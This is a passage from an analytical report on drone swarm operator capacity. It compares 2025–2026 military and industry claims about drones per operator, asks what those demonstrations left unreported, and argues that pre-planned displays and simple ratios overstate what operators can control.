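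The result supports Adams's view that the reliability of the vehicles matters more than their number. It also shows that a low workload score does not guarantee that the pilot is keeping up. When the bad weather report appeared, pilots were supposed to notice it and pause departures. In the first session, four of the six failed a question more than two minutes later that required them to have done so. Their average workload at the time was about 28, less than half the overload threshold.

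## What do current claims of one operator for many drones count?

Most armed forces and companies that gave a figure in 2025 and 2026 reported three to ten drones per operator. Operators in the older simulations handled similar numbers while commanding each vehicle individually, so these claims do not show that collective command has raised the limit. The larger figures mostly count drones in the air, with little information about who commanded them.

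The researchers at Fort Campbell in 2021 reported which vehicles were real, who helped the commander and what went wrong. Readers can ask for the same details about newer claims:

- How many vehicles flew at once, and how many were simulated? A total for the whole day can be several times higher than the number in the air.
- Did someone plan the routes beforehand? If so, much of the work took place before take-off.
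- What did the operator decide during the flight?
- Who launched, maintained and watched the vehicles?
- Did anyone jam the radio links, and did any vehicles fail?
- Did anyone measure the operator's workload?

### A fleet of unstated size and two strikes

On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced progress on the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that should let one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports the announcement but gives no number of vehicles. The Pentagon will publish results when the competition to develop the software ends.

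The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit helped launch that competition in January, with up to $100 million in awards (DIU, 2026). Companies have to build systems that turn a commander's spoken, typed or touch instructions into tasks for vehicles from different makers. One of the generals in charge wants operators to state effects, timing and limits in plain language, and always to understand what the system is doing and why. That understanding is probably harder to achieve, since Perkins found that group commands make individual robots harder to follow. An officer quoted by Newsroom America says the programme is building tools that cut operator workload, but the article reports no workload measurements.

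A week earlier, on 12 November, the US Army tested a swarm strike at Grafenwoehr in Germany. According to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (2026), one drone dropped smoke on the target, and drones launched from an uncrewed ground vehicle then carried out the strike autonomously. In a separate strike, soldiers flew a single drone using video from its camera.

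Defence Industry Europe does not give the number of drones in the autonomous strike. *R3NEGADE* (Δημητράτος, 2026), an article on a Greek defence site, puts it at 18 and adds that the Army had chosen the target beforehand. The article credits another news site for its information. Neither account says how many operators there were or what they could change after launch, so the number of drones per operator cannot be calculated from these accounts.

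The drone software company Auterion (2026) gave more detail about a Florida test it announced in January. One operator commanded three drones, which destroyed three targets at the same time. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes. The software navigated, flew the drones in formation, kept them apart and guided them onto their targets.

Who operated the drones is less clear. Auterion writes that members of the US armed forces observed the test, while Prus writes in *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* that they conducted it. The difference matters because a test run by a soldier with a few days' training is better evidence of what an army can do than one run by an engineer who helped write the software. Auterion's own wording supports only the claim that service members observed the test.

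Strikes like these are also too short to test how an operator copes with faults. Suppose a strike lasts five minutes and faults occur at random, with each drone needing help once every two hours on average, as in the one-hour budget. Three drones would have an 88% chance of finishing the strike without a fault, and 18 drones would finish almost half of their strikes without one. Over a full hour, 18 drones would have nine faults on average.

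### Seven drones, ten drones and three trucks

The French defence company Thales is developing a drone swarm system called SwarmMaster. According to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*, flight trials had begun by June 2026, the first planned use has one operator commanding seven quadcopters, and the product is due in 2027. On its product page, *SwarmMaster Droneteaming*, Thales claims that one operator can deploy "a maximum number of drones" but gives no figure.

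In Sweden, the aerospace company Saab worked with the armed forces and two government agencies on software for commanding swarms. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a demonstration video in which ten quadcopters take off and send back pictures of a snowy forest. Saab did not present ten as the most the system can handle. A company spokesperson said that a single operator can assign tasks to one or more swarms, for instance from a mobile phone. Sending a command this way takes little effort, but a phone screen would be a poor place to find out why a drone has stopped.

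*Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, describes China's Atlas system, which spreads the work over a ground combat vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. State television showed the three working together in March 2026. The article does not give the number of drones or the size of the crews. Calculating drones per soldier fairly would mean counting the people in all three vehicles, and calculating drones per operator would require knowing how many people are at the controls in the command vehicle.

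### What soldiers have managed

In April 2026, a brigade of the US 101st Airborne Division used dozens of drones and two ground robots to break through a mock enemy defence in Louisiana. Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026) describes five waves of five drones, some carrying weapons and some carrying smoke. Every drone had its own operator, so these waves were not swarms.

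In a separate exercise during the same training period, the brigade tried giving one soldier three drones. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said this "didn't work that well". By the time of the interview, a company from the brigade was testing newer swarm software in Montana, where one operator could fly three to five drones with fewer problems. Bell wants one operator to control 15 to 30, but that range is a goal, not a test result.

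According to DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), scouts in an Army exercise in the Mojave Desert that July also used swarm software to link three of their unit's 11 drones so that one operator could fly all three. The unit's captain said this freed the other soldiers for different tasks.

Soldiers told DefenseScoop that drones at the exercise overheated and lost their connection behind ridges, and that jammers disrupted the video until the drones climbed out of the jammers' range. DefenseScoop does not report whether the three linked drones had any of these problems, though one ridge or jammer could have cut all three links at once.

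These numbers look small compared with older demonstrations. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a July 2026 commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that researchers controlled 50 drones from one ground station in 2015 and that a fighter jet launched about 100 small drones in 2016. It also cites a 2007 prediction that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, and says that 100 are possible today.

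A ground station can seat more than one person, and a count of drones launched doesn't show who commanded them. The soldiers' 2026 figures come from people still learning the equipment. In the Mojave, the Army kept the manufacturers' staff out of the training area so that soldiers would have to manage without them. One manufacturer complained that it had very little time to train the operators. Commanding three drones under those conditions may be as much of an achievement as commanding a far larger swarm with its developers present.

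### The answers side by side

None of these accounts reports a workload measurement or mentions simulated vehicles. The table covers the other questions. "Not stated" means the accounts above omit the point, though the developers may have answered it elsewhere.

| System or trial | Drones per operator | Planned beforehand | Operator's decisions in flight | Support crew | Jamming or failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
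| Pentagon's Orchestrator | Not stated | Not stated | Effects, timing and limits (intended) | Not stated | Not stated |
| US Army, Germany | 18 drones by one account, operators not stated | The target | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Auterion, Florida | 3 | Not stated | Objectives and permission to strike | Not stated | "Contested" setting, no details |
| Thales SwarmMaster | 7 in the first planned use | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
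| Saab and Swedish forces | 10 in a video | Not stated | Tasks for one or more swarms | Not stated | Not stated |
| Atlas, China | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | A support vehicle, crew not stated | Not stated |
| US scouts, Mojave | 3 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated for the trio | Both at the exercise, not stated for the trio |
| US brigade, Louisiana and Montana | 3, later 3 to 5 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Unspecified problems |

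Because of these gaps, nobody can work out from the published ratios how close the operators were to their limit. The gaps do not show that the systems perform badly, since armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this information secret, especially how their drones respond to jamming.

### Why a pre-planned display proves little

RUSI points out that drone light shows are entirely pre-programmed, although some visions of Chinese drones swarming over Taiwan draw on them. Shows with hundreds of drones have shaped what many people imagine a swarm can do.

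Suppose that 500 drones perform a ten-minute show. Designers have already worked out every drone's position for every second, and software has checked that no two paths cross. The operator checks the weather, presses start and watches for danger. In the fan-out model, each drone's neglect time is the length of the show and its interaction time in flight is zero, so the equation sets no limit on the number of drones. The operator would do the same work with 5 drones or 5,000. If one drone fails, the show continues with one dot missing from the picture.

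In a search or an attack, losing a drone may leave a slope unsearched or a target intact, and a person or the software has to decide whether to send another. Operator capacity depends on how often a person has to make such decisions. A drone display that follows its plan from start to finish requires none of them, so it cannot show how many the operator could have handled.

A rough test for any demonstration is whether it would have gone differently if the operator had left after take-off. The light show would have looked the same. In Florida, the drones presumably could not have struck without the operator's permission. The published accounts of the German test leave this unclear.

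RUSI describes how one operator could use a planning app to send tens of larger fixed-wing drones on a preplanned long-range strike, which would take less time than planning each flight separately. This would let fewer people launch a bigger attack, but it would not show that one person could redirect all those drones if the targets moved.

CETC, a Chinese state-owned electronics group and drone developer, warned in a September 2026 article summarised by Liang that people are easily impressed by hundreds of drones flying together, but that this does not mean the drones are effective in combat. CETC also complained that the growing industry has produced duplicated projects and too much hype.

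CETC proposes judging a swarm on five abilities: surviving losses and interference, understanding its surroundings, planning, carrying out the mission, and learning from experience. It says Chinese swarms of identical drones can already recover from losses and jamming, but mixed swarms still struggle to do so where an enemy blocks their signals. The admission about mixed swarms is easier to believe than the claim about identical drones, which CETC has an interest in making. The admission also suggests that the Pentagon's mixed fleet may be a harder problem than a larger fleet of one type.

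All five abilities on CETC's list are abilities of the swarm. A system could do well on all of them and still leave its operator confused, so readers also need some measure of the operator's performance.

### The crew behind the operator

Ukraine offers little evidence about large swarms, although it has more experience of drone warfare than almost any other country. In a January 2025 article by Gosselin-Malo, the head of Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology hub, expected drone units to start moving from one drone per operator to swarms that year. Eighteen months later, RUSI found that nobody had used swarms on any meaningful scale on the Ukrainian battlefield. RUSI prefers the term "single operator, multi-platform" for what current technology can do.

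The best-known Ukrainian attack with many drones was Operation Spiderweb in 2025, which used 117 partly autonomous drones against Russian bombers. A RUSI commentary calls the attack swarm-like but does not report how many people flew the drones, so readers cannot calculate the number of drones per operator from it.

It does list the people who support each Ukrainian drone operator: drivers, engineers, and specialists in communications, electronic warfare and bomb assembly. It therefore describes the share of drone operators in an army as a misleading guide to how many people drone warfare requires.

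Swarm software mainly reduces the number of pilots needed. Suppose a crew of one pilot and four support staff flies one drone at a time. If new software lets the pilot fly ten, the ratio of drones to operators rises tenfold. If the same four support staff can prepare all ten drones, the number of drones per crew member also rises tenfold, from 0.2 to 2. But if ten drones need twelve support staff to arm, carry and repair them, the crew grows to 13 and the figure is only about 0.8. That is still about four times the original figure, but an army that relied on the ratio of drones to operators and kept the crew at five would be eight people short.

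Gosselin-Malo notes that the small drones in a typical swarm can fly for only about 30 minutes, so a crew has to carry plenty of spare batteries. On their first day in the Mojave, scouts tried to take 11 batteries up to an observation post for a single drone, along with its case. The climb exhausted the team, and they settled on two batteries. When soldiers carry a swarm on foot, the weight may limit the number of drones well before the operator's attention does.

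Some of the work takes place long before the flight. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* describes soldiers feeding images of battlefield objects into the software that will help a swarm recognise them. One drone pilot called it "a mammoth task". The usual ratio of drones to operators leaves this work out. It does not have to be repeated for every drone, so the effort per drone falls as the swarm grows.

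### The developers' case against counting drones

Companies that sell swarm software argue that the old ratio of operators to drones describes an outdated way of flying. Airbus (2026) contrasts several pilots who each command one aircraft with a group of drones that share one distributed intelligence. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says that what matters is how quickly a decision leads to a strike, and that "autonomous mass isn't about flying more drones".

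Thales' *AI-Driven Swarm Control* gives the most detailed version of the argument. In ordinary drone warfare, every drone needs a pilot and every pilot needs a radio link throughout the flight, so an army can run out of either pilots or radio frequencies. If the drones can fly and coordinate by themselves, the leader can concentrate on planning the manoeuvre and making sure it succeeds. The number of drones then depends mainly on the software and the budget.

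When Wing's pilots supervised about 90 simulated delivery drones instead of 30, their workload hardly changed, because most of their work concerned other aircraft. A company could also easily inflate its ratio of drones to operators by adding ten drones that circle uselessly, even though the operator would achieve nothing more.

But the argument holds only while the automation works, and the companies have published little about what happens when it doesn't. Thales writes that SwarmMaster lightens the operator's mental load but provides no data on workload. The system also works without a permanent radio link, which helps protect the operator from an enemy who might trace the signal. While the link is off, the drones cannot pass exceptions to the operator. This may reduce the operator's workload, but a drone in trouble has to wait for the next contact or solve the problem alone, so counting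 it as "under control" during that time stretches the term.

The companies also still use the ratio when it suits them. Auterion lists a "1:N operator-to-target kill ratio" among the main achievements of the Florida test, although N was three. The announcement doesn't give the time from the operator's decision to the strike, which it should have included if speed is the better measure.

It also leaves open whether the operator approved the three strikes one at a time or all together. DefenseScoop reports that, for one type of armed drone in the Mojave, the military required a person to take part in every decision that involved AI. Under a rule like that, every added target means another approval. A single ten-second approval for thirty targets would avoid the extra work but leave the operator a third of a second to consider each target.
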